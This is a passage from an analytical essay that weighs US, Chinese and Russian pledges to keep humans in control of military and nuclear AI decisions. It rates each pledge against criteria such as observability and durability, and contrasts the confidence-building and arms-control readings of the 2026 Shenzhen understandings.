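Russia has joined none of the human control pledges described here. As of October 2025, it had no clear official position on AI in nuclear weapons, and it opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It sounds more willing to hold nuclear talks in general. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said before the summit that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Moscow could therefore appear open without committing itself, since it expected Beijing to refuse.

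In 2024 an expert quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* predicted that Moscow might add a promise on AI to the wider security issues it wants to negotiate with Washington. Consistent with this, Ryabkov said it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone when new types of weapon are appearing. A government that plans to trade a pledge of human control for something else has a reason to withhold it even if it does not intend to automate a launch, so Russia's refusal is weak evidence about what its forces do. The lack of a Russian pledge is still a serious gap, because Russia reportedly still has Perimetr, the Soviet retaliation system.

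### What Bessent reported

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen. On 20 November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also put it more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both versions are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said, more vaguely, that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI.

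The understanding covers more than the Lima sentence, since it applies to conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. But it requires a smaller role for people, because "involved" is weaker than "in control". An officer who watches a system choose its targets, or who switched it on that morning, is arguably involved. Bessent's two versions also differ, since "any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, which "major military operation" might not. China's wording in September, that AI must stay under human control, is stronger than either.

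Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI. In the same interview he called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He presumably wanted to show that the rivalry would not undermine the promise. But if keeping the promise doesn't put either side at a disadvantage in that rivalry, a hostile state could make it as easily as a benign one. In his reported remarks, Bessent didn't explain how either government would put the understanding into practice. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

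### The results

The table leaves out the General Assembly vote and the Rome Declaration because neither commits a government. The entries are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several of them one step higher or lower.

| Pledge | Compatible aims | Hostile state would refuse | Control over own AI | Observable | Durable | Right parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | No | Not addressed | No | In words, so far | No, only allies |
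| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | No | Not addressed | No | In words, so far | Two of them |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Untested | Yes, for its purpose |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | Partly | No | Not addressed | Partly | Doubtful | The three largest |
| Human involvement, as Bessent reported it, November 2026 | Yes | No | Not addressed | No | Untested | Two of them |

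The pledges meet the condition of compatible aims better than any other, because each pledge concerns something that nearly every government wants to avoid. The three-power declaration meets it only partly, because Russia has used the fear of nuclear war to exert pressure.

A hostile state would be willing to make any of these pledges. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one. A formal commitment would be somewhat harder to abandon, but a hostile state with no wish to automate its launches could sign one too.

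The incident channel is the only one of the five pledges that allows for a government losing control of its AI. It gets "partly" on that condition because a notice helps after an accident but does not prevent one. It is also partly observable, since each side can see whether the other answers but not whether the answer is true. The three-power declaration is partly observable too, because outsiders can see whether a dialogue takes place. The human control pledges all fail on observability because nobody outside a country can see whether its officers control a launch decision.

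The pledges do best on durability. American officials have repeated the idea of human control under two presidents of different parties, and Chinese officials have now affirmed it twice. But repeating a pledge is easy, and none of these has yet been through a nuclear crisis between the countries that made it.

### Two readings

Lonergan argues that the September steps should be judged as confidence-building measures, and that people who dismiss them are applying the wrong test. The dialogue and the channel aren't arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them or include any means of verification or enforcement. The two countries compete fiercely over AI, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", but both have a reason to want confidence-building measures because they share worries about AI's part in nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position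 paper on military AI, China listed strategic miscalculation and damage to mutual trust among the dangers. Lonergan thinks the Cold War record offers some guidance, though today's politics and the nature of AI create new difficulties.

A more general reason for optimism is that talks about AI may make progress on nuclear risk where other efforts have failed. By late 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces had expired, and the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without agreement even though its chair had cut the draft down to the most basic principles. Perry World House hopes that nuclear risk reduction can "piggyback" on governments' interest in AI safety. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published before the two leaders met in May, predicted that they would avoid the subject of China's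 arsenal, but suggested that they could make important progress by telling each other which AI-related escalation risks they feared.

The critics think words have replaced action. Kimball calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account. After the Shenzhen summit he welcomed the statement that nobody should fight a nuclear war but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." He wants the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control, and would require their military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks. A rival would at least learn something new from such reports, though it couldn't easily check them.

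Lonergan's standard is fairer to the incident channel, which nobody designed to limit weapons, but the human control statements don't meet it. She says confidence-building measures should reduce opacity and help rivals communicate. The Lima sentence and Bessent's understanding reveal nothing about either country's systems and give neither government a new way to contact the other. Kimball's criticism is therefore mostly right about the statements but too harsh if applied to the channel. Whether the channel deserves credit depends on details that Washington and Beijing have not made public, above all who answers it and what that person may say without asking permission.
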